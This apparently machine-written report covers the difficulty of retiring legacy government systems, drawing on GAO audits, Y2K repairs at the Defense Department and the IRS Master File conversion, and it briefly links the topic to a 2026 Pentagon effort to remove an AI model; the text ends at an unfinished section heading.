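# Removing deeply integrated software from government and defense, and what it implies for removing an AI

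## What makes a working government system hard to retire

Governments do much of their daily work on old software. A legacy system is outdated software or hardware that an organization still depends on for work such as paying staff or collecting taxes. Many legacy systems are mission-critical, meaning that a failure would stop an agency or military force from doing its main job. Decommissioning a system means switching it off for good, after its work has moved elsewhere or ended.

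In June 2019 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, named ten federal legacy systems as the most critical to modernize. By February 2025, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), agencies had finished modernizing three of them, at the Department of Defense, the Small Business Administration and the Office of Personnel Management. The Department of Health and Human Services expected to finish its system at the end of fiscal year 2035, and the Department of Homeland Security had no completion date for its system. Age may have mattered, since agencies had finished three of the five systems that were under 35 years old in 2019 and none of the five older ones, but ten systems are too few to prove much. GAO had chosen the ten from a list of 65 systems, and agencies had finished 28 of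 those.

For its 2025 review, GAO asked 24 agencies for their three worst systems, scored the resulting 69 on age, vendor support, security risk, operating cost and a dozen other attributes, and selected the 11 with the highest scores. These were 23 to 60 years old, and seven had known security vulnerabilities that only modernization could fix. GAO then checked whether each agency's plans included milestones, a description of the work, and an explanation of what would happen to the old system. Three systems, at Homeland Security, Interior and the Environmental Protection Agency, had complete plans. Six had incomplete plans, and the systems at Defense and Energy had none. Of the nine plans, five had complete milestones, four fully described the work, and only three fully explained what would happen to the old system. Seven of the eight systems without a complete plan were already being modernized.

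The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology (IT), and agencies typically report that about 80 percent of it goes to running and maintaining what they already have. Nobody knows how much of that maintenance money goes to legacy systems, because the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, does not make agencies label them. KUAF's *Old government tech poses cybersecurity risks, warns GAO official* (2026), a public radio piece built on an interview with GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity, Dave Hinchman, describes everything not spent on new technology as going to outdated technology, but GAO's own claim is narrower. The 11 systems on the 2025 list cost about $754 million a year in total, which is under 1 percent of the $83 billion that the 24 agencies planned to spend on operations and maintenance in fiscal 2025.

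That small share makes it hard to win support for replacement. Hinchman described officials who struggle to show why a given system deserves money that could go to something else. The savings also come slowly. Congress set up the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 to pay for replacing old systems. Twenty-four projects with money from the fund were expected to save about $756 million in all, but by December 2023 they had saved $14.8 million.

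Agencies do not agree on which systems count as legacy. The Department of Defense calls a system legacy when it is due for retirement within three years, so a system can avoid the label as long as nobody sets a retirement date. The department's entry on the 2025 list is a 60-year-old system for managing contracts. Officials wrote a plan to modernize it in 2015 but never carried it out, and they failed to get funding for it in the following years.

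GAO recommended in 2016 that OMB direct agencies to identify the systems they should modernize or replace. OMB drafted guidance but never issued it, and in March 2024 it told GAO that it considered the matter closed. GAO disagreed and asked Congress to act instead. GAO still listed that request as open as of February 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Legacy IT Reduction Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8408, was introduced two months later. It would give each agency's chief information officer one year to list every legacy system in use, and each agency head two years to write a plan for updating or retiring those systems. FedScoop's *House bill wants CIOs, agency heads to hit the gas on legacy* (2026) names four sponsors, from both parties. The bill authorizes no new money and would lapse after six years. It also exempts national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence,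 command and weapons systems, so the lists would omit the most sensitive military networks.

H.R. 8408 appears to have stalled. It is missing from the list of approved bills in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) of May 20. In late June, PolicySoup's *H.R. 8408 (119th) Legislative Design* still had it in committee, and LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB8408* listed no companion bill. In November Hinchman was still telling interviewers that action by Congress would be very helpful. Another bill, H.R. 2985, has gone further, leaving committee by a vote of 42 to 0, as reported in FedScoop's *Bills to fund TMF, overhaul IT procurement move forward in House*. It would revive the modernization fund, which Congress let expire in late 2025, and order agencies to list their legacy systems.

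### One payroll program and the five systems it feeds

An invented example helps show why a list is hard to compile and why removal can cost more than the program did. Suppose that in 1985 a department wrote a payroll program for its civilian staff, for $2 million in today's money. Every two weeks the program works out everyone's pay and sends the results to five other systems: bank payments, tax reporting, pensions, the accounting ledger and building passes. The department now wants to remove the program.

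Each of the five links is an interface, a connection through which two systems exchange data, each relying on the other's format and timing. The department's diagram shows four of them. The fifth is undocumented and dates from 1998, when a programmer set up the pass system to read a copy of the payroll file every night and cancel the pass of anyone no longer on it. If the department relies on its diagram and switches the program off, the pass system keeps reading the last file it received. People who leave the department after that still have passes that open its doors, and no error message appears.

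An inventory, which lists every place a system is used and everything that depends on it, is meant to prevent this. H.R. 8408 calls for less detail. For each legacy system, OMB would have to consider including whether it connects to a newer one. The payroll office could truthfully answer yes and still not know about the building passes.

An old system may contain rules that are recorded nowhere else. Suppose a 1991 labor settlement gives night staff at one shipyard a supplement. The settlement never reached the pay manual and survives only as eleven lines of code, whose author retired in 2009. A new program built from the manual would underpay those staff. Agencies can also run short of people who understand the old code. GAO found that they struggle to hire people who know COBOL, a business programming language from the 1960s, and sometimes pay a premium for them. Hinchman described the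 same problem with the tax agency's master file of individual taxpayers.

The usual way to catch a forgotten rule is to run the old and new systems in parallel and compare their results before switching the old one off. The first comparison would show a difference in the shipyard's pay slips. But parallel running means paying for two systems, often for longer than planned. When the Department of Education's student aid office fell behind in replacing its systems, keeping one old system past its planned end cost an estimated $26.5 million or more.

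The department also needs a fallback, a manual or automated way to do the work while a system is off. In 1985 clerks could have calculated the pay by hand. The department has since abolished their posts, so the old program is the only fallback for its replacement and has to keep running until the department has confirmed that the new one works.

Recertification comes last. It is the security and performance approval that changed software needs before it can run on a government or classified network. The new payroll program needs it, and the five receiving systems may need it again because the code that reads the payroll file has changed.

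The rough costs here are invented, like the program itself. Tracing the connections costs $0.3 million, recovering the rules $0.5 million, altering the five receiving systems $1.5 million, a year of parallel running $1 million, and recertifying six systems $0.6 million. The total is $3.9 million, nearly twice the price of the original program, and the department still has to pay for writing the new one. The total depends mostly on the number of connected systems, so a program half as long with the same five receiving systems would cost nearly as much to remove.

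The Department of Energy told GAO that it is first moving several functions with heavy dependencies from its 25-year-old human resources system to a new platform, a step it planned to finish in December 2026. It intends to plan for the remaining functions and dependent systems only after that. At Health and Human Services, the completion date for a system that supports clinics slipped five years to 2035 for lack of money. Some of the interfaces there connect to organizations the department does not control, and officials said a firm date would depend on how many tribal and urban Indian organizations join.

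### Repair, swap, replacement and removal

Officials use the word "modernize" for several jobs that have little in common except the old system they start from, so estimates for one job are a poor guide to another.

Repair fixes a fault and leaves the system in place. In the payroll case, that might mean correcting a tax rate. The interfaces don't change and nobody downstream notices. Each repair is usually the cheapest choice at the time, which is how systems stay in use for 60 years. In FedScoop's *DOJ's top IT official wants to 'tear down' legacy systems* (2026), Nikki Collier, chief information officer of the Justice Department, complained of "decades and decades of putting band-aids on systems" that agencies should plan to tear down. She added that she had no new money to do it.

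A swap replaces one component with another that does the same job through the same interfaces. Connected systems should be unaffected, but a failed installation can disrupt them, as one did at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in November 2026. The FAA was moving the network that links its air traffic control centers from copper lines to fiber, with new routers, the devices that direct traffic between parts of a network. According to testimony by FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford, reported in *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* (Wilkinson, 2026), a technician for the contractor, L3Harris, tried to install a new device in El Dorado, Arkansas, on October 21 and gave up. When he returned on November 13, a fault he did not know about in the fiber line kept the router from configuring itself, and he forced the installation through.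 That set off a cascade on the backup copper line, and a flood of signaling spread across the network, making the control centers' communications and data unstable. The FAA halted departures nationwide. The stop delayed more than 10,000 flights that day, according to *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026).

L3Harris's account differed in emphasis, blaming an incompatibility between two types of router that years of testing had not revealed and that the move to fiber made worse. The FAA was still evaluating its own analysis when Bedford testified. In both accounts the problem arose where new equipment met old, and in Bedford's the backup line spread it. The incident involved one router, while the FAA's plan covers more than 3,600. L3Harris had earlier told lawmakers that it had installed 400 upgraded routers, of which 69 were operational.

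Replacing a whole system is a larger job because the new software takes over all of the old system's work and usually has new interfaces. Every connected system then has to change, and so do users' habits. The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernize its health records system. It abandoned the first three attempts because of problems with planning, cost and delays. The fourth, which began in 2017 and would replace the old system with a commercial product, reached five medical centers before the department paused it in April 2023 because veterans and clinicians found it inadequate. The department installed the new system at one more center in March 2024, and that December it announced it would resume the rollout. At the FAA, modernization projects can take more than 12 years on average after the agency has planned them.

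Removing a system without replacing it is the least documented kind of retirement. The agency either gives up the function or hands it back to people. It couldn't do this with payroll, because staff still have to be paid, but it may well do it with a reporting tool or a product it now considers dangerous. This work is an extraction, which means removing a system along with the connections, habits and products that depend on it. A replacement can leave the interfaces in place, but an extraction requires the agency to find and close every one, and agencies rarely plan for that. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported in August 2024 that the IRS had marked 107 legacy systems for retirement but had specific decommissioning plans for only two.

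The question now applies to AI in military networks because the Pentagon set out in 2026 to remove Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, from its systems. A military that no longer trusts an AI cannot comfortably leave it running for another year while staff look for remaining interfaces, as it might with software it had merely outgrown.

Claude is a large language model, an AI trained on large amounts of text. It answers requests in ordinary language and can write code. Such a model works as an AI agent when it has its own access rights and uses other software to carry out multi-step tasks. Either way, it produces leftover output, meaning code, data, plans and settings that stay in use after the AI is gone. The payroll program only sent numbers to the accounting ledger. An AI in its place might also have written part of the ledger's code, which would keep running after the department switched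 the AI off.

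## Year 2000 repairs in the U.S. federal government and military

In the late 1990s, under the Year 2000 (Y2K) program, the U.S. government searched nearly all of its software for a single fault in how computers stored dates. Agencies had to find every system they depended on and change it before a fixed deadline. They largely succeeded by repairing and keeping old systems, at nearly four times the first cost estimate.

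### The date fault and the repair sequence

For decades programmers had saved storage space by writing a year as two digits, so that 97 stood for 1997. In that format 1900 and 2000 look the same. A program that works out the age of someone born in 1958 by subtracting the stored years gets it right in 1999 and wrong a year later:

99 − 58 = 41, but 00 − 58 = −58 (the person is 42)

Two-digit years also break programs that sort or compare dates, because 00 comes before 99. Some failed years early. The Defense Logistics Agency, which manages the military's supplies, had a system that used dates to select items for deletion. The system wrongly selected more than 90,000 items before the Defense Department noticed in 1996, according to GAO's *Defense Computers* (1998), an audit of the department's Y2K effort. The fault could also affect equipment with date-sensitive chips, such as telephone switches,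 elevators and some weapons. Programs could also get February 29, 2000 wrong, because most century years are not leap years. Bill Curtis, who ran the Pentagon's repair effort, said tests found almost as many leap-year errors as century errors, according to Stone's *Y2K* (2000).

Programmers could repair a system by widening every year to four digits, or by keeping two digits and adding a rule for reading them, a method called windowing. Widening is permanent, but it changes the data format, so every connected system has to change too. A typical windowing rule reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. Windowing is cheaper and leaves the interfaces unchanged, but the rule eventually stops working, in this example at the end of 2029. The Defense Department relied heavily on windowing. Curtis said that permanent fixes everywhere would have caused "a huge information technology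 traffic jam."

GAO set out a sequence for the work in an assessment guide, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, and Defense adopted a similar one. It had five phases:

- **Awareness:** the agency defined the problem, found a senior sponsor and set up a team.
- **Assessment:** staff listed their systems, ranked them by importance and began planning for failures.
- **Renovation:** programmers converted, replaced or eliminated systems and modified the interfaces.
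- **Validation:** testers checked the changed systems, alone and together, in conditions close to real use.
- **Implementation:** the agency put the changed systems into service.

The consultants Mitre and Gartner expected the last three phases to take about 70 percent of the effort. They expected testing alone to take 45 percent, more than rewriting the dates.

### How the cost estimates rose

In February 1997 the 24 largest federal departments and agencies expected Year 2000 repairs to cost $2.3 billion. By May 1999 their estimate was $8.7 billion, and $1.2 billion of that increase had come in the previous three months, as the head of GAO told senators in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999). Defense's estimate rose from $969.6 million to $3.66 billion, the Treasury's rose from $318.5 million to $1.9 billion, and Health and Human Services' grew twelvefold, from $90.7 million to $1.11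 billion.

Part of the growth came from the way agencies made their first estimates. Defense suggested multiplying the number of lines of code by $1.10 for ordinary software and by $8 for weapons, then refining the figure once staff had looked at the systems. In 1996 the Army applied the formula to the software that tracks its aircraft, missiles, tanks and spare parts, which had 561 subsystems and 10.2 million lines of code, and got $8.4 million, according to Nextgov's *GAO: DOD system puts soldiers at risk* (1997). Eight months later, staff examined the software in detail and raised the estimate to $12.4 million. Many parts of the department never refined their first figures, and some left systems out. The Army command responsible for most of the service's unrepaired systems omitted 328 of 505 systems from its estimate, according to Route Fifty's *GAO: Army needs to improve its 2000 program*.

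No exact total exists for what the government spent on Year 2000 repairs. Nine of the 24 agencies told GAO that they had not separately tracked their actual costs through 1998, and OMB's total for May 1999 was $688 million lower than the sum of the agencies' reports. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, put Defense's spending at about $3.6 billion over five fiscal years in its *Update on the Year 2000 (Y2K)*. That averages about $130,000 for each of the department's roughly 28,000 information systems, though the money also paid for new equipment and large exercises.

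Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money in October 1998, including $1.1 billion for the Department of Defense. By the time the department planned how to spend the first $935 million, its effort had moved to testing (almost $525 million), contingency planning (about $262 million) and exercises ($148 million).

Agencies also put off other work to make the repairs. The agency that ran Medicare delayed seven provisions of a 1997 budget law because they required changes to systems it was still repairing. The IRS commissioner gave Congress a list of 28 proposed tax provisions that could disrupt the agency's repairs, and Congress delayed the start dates of 13. The State Department stopped developing systems unrelated to Y2K. GAO could not say how much work agencies had postponed across the government, so the $8.7 billion figure does not include it.

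### What auditors found at Defense in 1998

The Department of Defense had 1.5 million computers and 10,000 networks, and it left the repairs to the military services and agencies that owned them. They had to pay for the work from their existing budgets. Five full-time staff at headquarters oversaw 23 major components of the department and had no authority to question the progress reports they received.

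The Defense Department did not have a complete list of its systems. Between November 1997 and February 1998, its count of systems that were not mission-critical grew by more than 3,700 because the military services and agencies were still finding them. They also disagreed about what to count. The F-16 fighter program reported 86 systems aboard the aircraft and the F-15 program reported 32, while the programs for the C-17 transport and the B-2 bomber each reported the whole aircraft as one. In February 1998, officials classified the central database as secret because they were concerned that it exposed detailed information about every mission-critical system on the internet. System managers could no longer use it to update their progress or check on the systems theirs connected to, and the Navy, which had no other inventory, had to build a new one.

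Some of this was due to poor management, and some to the nature of software. After the rollover, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, studied how the Air Force had handled the problem. *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007), the council's report, recounts a March 2000 meeting at which an air wing commander pointed to a building across the street with a faulty roof. Everyone could see where the roof was and which parts broke the building code, and repairing it would not affect any other roof on the base. With the base's software, it was hard to tell where a system began and ended, who was using it, or what they were using it for. Air Force staff added that the service funded each system separately, so nobody had much reason to map how the systems worked together.

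Records of the interfaces between systems were less complete than the list of systems. In February 1998, seven of 28 components, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported no interface information, and four more, including the National Security Agency, entered "to be determined." None of the components that GAO reviewed had finished the written agreements it was supposed to sign with the owners of connected systems. An exercise in July 1997 had already shown that a failure could spread between connected computers. Testers turned the clocks forward on the Global Command and Control System, which gives commanders at 700 sites a shared picture of the battlefield. One part failed and sent error messages to the main computer, which shut down although it had no date fault of its own.

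The Defense Department was also repairing minor systems almost as quickly as vital ones. In February 1998, 83 percent of the mission-critical systems under repair had reached renovation or testing, compared with about 80 percent of the others. Each component set its own priorities, so the department could not tell whether one component's "mission-critical" video conferencing system mattered more than another's logistics system. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, estimated that a proper ranking would shrink the list of top-priority systems at least tenfold.

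Claims that systems were ready often lacked proof. Headquarters did not check the figures it passed to OMB, and audits of the Army and Air Force found that the services' records differed greatly from those of the people who ran the systems. In August 1998, the Defense inspector general's office examined a group of joint military centers and found that they had not assessed 56 of their 100 mission-critical systems. The centers had labeled some systems compliant without validating them and had not documented most of the assessments they had done. The audit was not public until 2015, when Nextgov reported on it in *Pentagon Bungled Y2K Planning, According to Newly Declassified Docs*.

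The Defense Logistics Agency and the Navy's supply command also had no contingency plans when GAO first visited, because they expected every repair to be finished on time and to work. The Navy required plans only for systems that were running late, which by its own schedule meant fewer than 2 percent of its 812 mission-critical systems.

GAO concluded that some mission-critical systems were almost certain to fail unless the Department of Defense changed course. The department accepted all of the recommendations, but a spokeswoman quoted in Nextgov's *GAO report hits DOD Y2K efforts* (1998) defended its decentralized approach and expressed a high degree of certainty that the critical systems would be ready by January 1, 1999. The department missed that date, and its February 1999 report still listed 492 mission-critical systems being assessed, fixed, tested or installed, and 225 due to be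 replaced or retired, according to Brock (1999), in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, GAO's testimony to a House hearing that March.

### The change of course in August 1998

In August 1998 the Secretary of Defense declared that progress on Y2K repairs had been insufficient and told commanders to treat Y2K as a threat to military readiness. Until then most commanders had left the problem to their technical staff. The department built up a program office of more than 50 people under a full-time executive. It also made the next year's technology funding depend on accurate records and completed interface agreements. The Army, which had been late with its agreements in the spring, reported by October 1 that it had approved one for every data exchange involving a mission-critical system. That date comes from GAO's record of the Army's response to a separate audit with the same main title, *Defense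 Computers* (1998).

Robert Lieberman, the department's assistant inspector general for auditing, called the Secretary's order a decisive turning point. He told the same House hearing, in *The Year 2000 Technology Challenge at the Department of Defense* (1999), that the share of mission-critical systems certified as compliant had risen from 39 percent in August 1998 to 72 percent in February 1999. But by his own counts, the number of certified systems rose by 434 in those six months, compared with 530 in the six months before. The percentage climbed faster because the list of mission-critical systems got shorter. Working back from his figures, Defense had about 3,200 such systems in August and about 2,300 in February. By 2000 the total usually given was 2,100.

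The list may have been shortened for a legitimate reason, since the Science Board had said that it was far too long. Lieberman also reported that audits from late 1998 and early 1999 were generally much more positive than earlier ones, so the later certifications may have rested on better evidence. But the percentages that Congress saw reflected both the repair of systems and their removal from the list.

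### Testing whole missions in 1999

Certifying one system at a time could not show whether the systems would work together. Lieberman warned that fixes by the many different firms and individuals rewriting code might be incompatible. For example, if one system used windowing to read 35 as 1935 and another used it to read 35 as 2035, each would work as designed, but they would disagree about every date between their cut-off years.

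Defense therefore tested in three layers, according to GAO's *Defense Computers* (1999). The military services checked that their own connected systems worked together. Senior officials in charge of areas such as logistics and medical care tested whole processes, such as a soldier's request for ammunition, from the first form to delivery. The combatant commands, which direct U.S. forces in a region or for a particular kind of mission, then ran military exercises with computer clocks set forward. Congress had required at least 25 of these exercises, including at least two by each command.

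For an exercise, a command chose a mission, listed its essential tasks, and identified the fewest systems that could support them. Officials called these systems the thin line. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile and air attacks, counted 65 systems in the thin line for its warning task. GAO staff watched NORAD's missile-warning exercise and judged it well run. The date changes worked. A tape drive failed at one sensor site, and the test wrongly recorded debris from one missile as a new launch, but officials spotted both problems immediately and continued the exercise.

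Across all the commands, Defense had 2,107 mission-critical systems by its final count, and 452 of them were on the master thin-line list. After setting aside systems that already had a trusted record or did not process dates, the commands had 358 to evaluate. DOT&E counted 34 hard failures and 8 soft ones. Some only put the wrong date on a message header or a fax, while others corrupted the exchange of data or images. Some occurred in systems that the services had already certified as compliant. The commands did not fix eight of the hard failures, a category that covered faults with no good fix and systems due for replacement. The commands still completed their critical missions, usually by switching to other systems and manual procedures.

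Many of the other problems were unrelated to the year 2000. Staff kept installing uncertified new versions of programs, and offices with different versions could not exchange data. One command planned to fall back on satellite terminals and radios if its computers failed. When it rehearsed the plan, none of that equipment worked, partly because some of it had been in storage or switched off for years. Getting parts and updating the equipment took several days.

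DOT&E thought the thin lines were the most valuable result. Before Y2K, no command had worked out which systems it needed to fight, and when they did, they found that on average only a third of their systems were critical. But the exercises were expensive and late. In June 1999, with the tests under way, 245 mission-critical systems were still not compliant.

### What failed at the rollover

In December 1999 OMB reported that 99.9 percent of mission-critical systems at the 24 agencies were compliant, up from 21 percent in May 1997. In the most serious known military failure, the Defense Department lost the ability to process information from one of its satellite intelligence systems shortly after midnight Greenwich time on January 1, 2000. John Hamre, the deputy secretary, said that the fault was in the ground processing station and that the satellites themselves were working. Staff switched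 to backup procedures, which met the department's high-priority needs but operated below the normal level of activity.

Accounts of how long the failure lasted differ because they measure different things. CNN reported that several spy satellites were blind for about two hours before a backup took over, and the department's news service gave a few hours. The station returned to full service on January 3, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review of lessons from the program. The station had probably been reported as ready, since OMB's December count showed almost no systems outstanding.

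Civilian failures were small. A wind-shear warning system failed at eight FAA sites for about two hours, which could have affected flights if the weather had been severe. By mid-February, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from doctors and other providers who had not upgraded their software. Louisiana's system for checking Medicaid eligibility went down for about ten hours on February 29 because it did not accept the date.

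### Why the program worked, and whether the threat was exaggerated

The deadline helped because nobody could postpone it the way Health and Human Services postponed the end of its clinic system to 2035. But it was not enough, since Defense's components were still behind in the summer of 1998, although a November 1995 memo had told them to start work. Attention from Congress and the Secretary of Defense seems to have mattered more there. Congressional committees held over 100 hearings in four years, one House subcommittee published grades for each agency, and the Pentagon's main change of course followed an order from the Secretary. OMB did not release Defense's share of the emergency money until March 1999, when about 70 percent of its mission-critical systems were already compliant, so the money mainly paid for testing and fallbacks. The money mattered more at the Treasury, where officials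 said they could not have made some critical systems ready without it.

The fault was also much the same everywhere, so programmers knew what to look for and agencies could copy one another's methods. A tester could check any system by turning its clock forward. According to OMB, commercial tools partly automated the repairs and averted a feared shortage of programmers. An agency replacing a payroll program gets much less help from others because its pay rules differ from theirs.

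These explanations come mostly from people who ran the program. GAO drew its lessons from a meeting of 22 officials and executives, documents that nine agencies wrote about their own work, and reports by bodies such as the President's Y2K council. It did not check the agencies' documents.

Others concluded that Y2K had never been much of a threat. In 1997 the director of the Army's logistics software center called GAO's warnings "a bit of an exaggeration," and Nextgov's 2015 article described the rollover as largely a dud. The National Research Council noted that many people regarded Y2K as a non-event or a hoax, which discouraged researchers from studying it. Some of the evidence supports the skeptics, since many of the faults found in testing were cosmetic and the providers who had skipped the repairs mostly just had their claims sent back.

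Nobody left a comparable set of military systems unrepaired, so the quiet rollover doesn't show whether the repairs were necessary. The failures found beforehand are better evidence. The supply system was picking out the wrong items in 1996, the command system shut down when testers moved its clock in 1997, and more than half of the 730,000 personal computers that Defense had checked by early 1998 had a date problem. These failures show that the threat to some vital systems was real. The case that the threat was exaggerated is stronger for the thousands of minor systems, which Defense repaired at nearly the same pace as the vital ones, but no published account separately reports what Defense spent on them.

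### How few systems agencies shut down

The sequence allowed agencies to eliminate a system as well as repair or replace it, and they rarely chose to. When GAO reviewed the Army in 1998, the service had 376 mission-critical systems. Of these, 160 were already ready, and the Army planned to repair 120, replace 78 and shut down 18. Fewer than one in 20 were to disappear without a replacement, even though the Army had to examine all of them anyway and had a strong reason to avoid repairs. The figures for the whole department in February 1998 are similar:

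| Defense systems, February 1998 | Mission-critical | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Already compliant | 530 | 8,196 |
| To repair | 1,891 | 15,786 |
| To replace | 330 | 380 |
| To retire | 164 | 1,309 |
| Total | 2,915 | 25,671 |

The Defense Department planned to retire 5.6 percent of its mission-critical systems and 5.1 percent of the rest, though these figures don't show how many it actually shut down. The systems it did retire were probably the easy ones to remove. GAO told senators in 1999 that Y2K had led agencies across the government to get rid of systems "of marginal value."

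The Y2K record gives a fair idea of what it takes to find, rank and test thousands of connected systems, but it offers little evidence about removing one that people rely on. Repaired systems kept their users, their data and most of their interfaces, so agencies seldom had to attempt a removal.

According to the chair of the President's Y2K council, no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before the Year 2000 program, and many had one afterward. Keeping these inventories current was harder, and by 2016 GAO was again asking OMB to make agencies identify their old systems.

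Many of the repairs were also temporary. Curtis said in January 2000 that some of the Defense Department's windowing fixes would last only five years and others as many as 50. A system that interprets 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 will read 2030 as 1930 unless someone repairs it again first.

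## Tax and benefit systems written in COBOL and assembly language

Programmers fixing the Year 2000 problem changed how systems handled dates and mostly left the rest of the code alone. Moving a system out of an old programming language is a larger job because the new code has to reproduce everything the old code does. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has been trying since the 1980s to modernize the programs that keep individual taxpayers' accounts. By 2026 it had moved the most complex of them into a modern language, but much of the old system was still running.

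### The Individual Master File

The IRS collects more than $4.9 trillion in taxes a year and pays out more than $640 billion in refunds. The Individual Master File is its authoritative record of individual tax accounts. Virtually all IRS applications depend, directly or indirectly, on the file's output, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025). Over 60,000 employees work on taxpayers' cases through a separate system that draws on the master files and sends changes back to them.

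The programs contain about 961,000 lines of code, and some of them date from 1963, according to *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Making Progress* (2020), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS. The system also contains COBOL, but most of the difficulty lies in the assembly language. Both Treasury systems on GAO's 2025 list of critical legacy systems use the same two languages.

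The Master File works in batches. The IRS collects returns, payments and corrections and passes them through a series of programs, called runs, in a fixed order. The early runs prepare the transactions. Runs 12 and 15 contain most of the tax logic. They post each transaction to the right account, work out what the taxpayer owes or is owed, and decide what should happen next, such as a refund or a notice. A taxpayer who pays a bill in the morning and phones that afternoon may find that the account still shows the debt, because the payment has not yet been through the runs. The IRS wants to process each event as it arrives instead.

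The work also changes over the IRS's weekly processing cycles. Some cycles are mostly refunds, while others involve many complicated returns filed after an extension, or end-of-year processing, so a replacement that works in July may still fail in March.

### Why tax rules are hard to move out of assembly language

A line of COBOL can read almost like English, as in SUBTRACT PAYMENT FROM BALANCE. Assembly language is one step above the ones and zeros that a computer executes, and programmers write it for a particular type of machine. In assembly, the same subtraction takes several instructions, which copy the number at one position in memory, subtract the number at another, and store the result at a third. A reader can't tell from those instructions that the first number is a tax balance. Java, which the IRS chose as the replacement, runs on many kinds of computer and lets a programmer name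 the balance and the payment.

Some of the old IRS programs also use irregular conventions that modern languages don't have, such as modifying their own instructions while they run, so a programmer has to follow the code step by step to be sure what it will do. TIGTA found that an assembly programmer could need years to become proficient in the logic of the core programs.

Congress keeps changing the tax law as well, and programmers have to add each change to code that others wrote decades earlier. The 2017 tax act delayed the conversion by five months, because the IRS had to update the old programs more extensively than usual and then change the new code to match. The code is probably the only complete record of many of these rules, and few people can still read it. In its *Capital Investment Plan* for fiscal 2027, the IRS said that new staff are increasingly unfamiliar with the old languages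 and that the employees who know them are eligible to retire.

### Tax Systems Modernization and the first CADE

The first attempt, Tax Systems Modernization, was meant to make tax processing almost paperless. GAO's *Tax Systems Modernization* (1995) reported that the IRS had spent $2.5 billion on it since 1986 and expected to spend more than $8 billion through 2002. GAO's *Actions Underway But IRS Has Not Yet Corrected Management and Technical Weaknesses* (1996) cited its earlier warning that pervasive management and technical weaknesses put the effort at serious risk.

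The IRS then canceled or suspended 12 major programs, its technology chief, Arthur Gross, said in Time's *An Overtaxed IRS*. These included a $44.8 million system that was supposed to give customer service staff all of a taxpayer's data in one step, and a $17 million program for filing returns from home computers. Route Fifty's *IG, GAO again assail IRS on modernization* (2000) put the cost of failed modernization at more than $3 billion over a decade. That total may overstate the waste, since Time reported that $1 billion had gone to upgrading old systems and improving customer service. GAO told the magazine that the IRS's books were too poor to show how it had spent the rest.

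The second attempt, the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), was narrower. This new database would take over accounts from the Master File in stages, and the IRS planned to finish it by 2012. In 2009 CADE processed 40 million returns and produced refunds one to eight days faster than the old system, according to Route Fifty's *Stuck in the mud* (2010). But it had cost over $400 million and delivered only about 15 percent of its intended capability when the IRS suspended new work on it, GAO reported in 2009.

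CADE was handling about 30 percent of individual returns that year, according to TIGTA (2009), but had delivered only about 15 percent of its planned capability. This was probably because the IRS moved simpler accounts first and left the hard ones in the Master File. Counting the returns or accounts that a new system has taken over can therefore make a replacement look closer to completion than it is.

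### CADE 2 and the automatic translator

The IRS began defining a new strategy, CADE 2, in August 2008. It expected the first benefits in 2012 and planned three phases, according to GAO's *IRS Should Finish Defining Benefits and Improve Cost Estimates* (2011). In the second phase, due in 2014, the IRS would rewrite core parts of the Master File. It changed its plans several times, and by 2021 it had moved the target for that phase to 2023, nine years later than planned.

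At first the IRS hoped software would do the rewriting. No commercial product could convert its assembly language to Java, so in 2014 it started building its own Auto-Translator Tool. The tool found patterns in the old code and replaced them with equivalent Java. It then compared the results byte by byte with those of the original. The IRS intended to use the tool for runs 12 and 15.

Three reviews persuaded the agency to change course. In October 2015 the MITRE Corporation, which runs research centers for the government, found that the tool would not perform well enough to meet the schedule and did not adequately capture the tax rules. MITRE also found that the tool carried the old data structures and program design into Java, which made the new code needlessly complex and impossible to maintain. In December 2016 the IRS's own programmers judged the translated code for run 12 to be more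 complex than either the original or ordinary Java. Anyone working on it would also still have to learn how IBM mainframes worked, which the conversion was supposed to make unnecessary. In July 2017 the consulting firm Deloitte advised the IRS to use the translated code as a reference and not put it into service.

The IRS took that advice in September 2017. For each real situation, such as a payment or an adjustment to a tax bill, its teams now identified the code involved, then designed and tested that code in Java. TIGTA considered this approach effective for a system of that size. It had looked for a precedent and found one company that had successfully converted an assembly language program of 10,000 lines to Java, but Runs 12 and 15 had about 146,000 active lines, and the IRS counted supporting software as the equivalent of another 68,000.

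The project, called the Individual Tax Processing Engine, fell behind almost immediately. It missed its productivity targets in seven consecutive ten-week work periods. Managers had set the first estimates in 2017 without knowing how much effort the work would take, and they later added 40 people. A government shutdown, which delayed the arrival of new staff, cost another five months. The main dates moved as follows:

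| Milestone | Earlier date | Later date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java code finished | August 2021 | September 2022 | A fuller count of the work |
| Java code finished | September 2022 | April 2023 | Staff moved to pandemic relief and the 2021 filing season |
| Engine in service | January 2025 | Summer 2025 | Unfinished fixes and the risk of a failure during filing season |

By October 2021 the teams had converted 168,454 of the 214,000 lines, or 79 percent, according to TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project's Estimation Methodology Aligns with Best Practices* (2022). An independent contractor had already warned that the tax rules were so deeply embedded in the new code that finding and changing them would be nearly as cumbersome as before. The IRS was still documenting those rules in early 2022. Many people know Java, so the conversion solves the shortage of assembly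 programmers, but it doesn't by itself make the tax logic easier to understand.

### How the IRS checked the new engine

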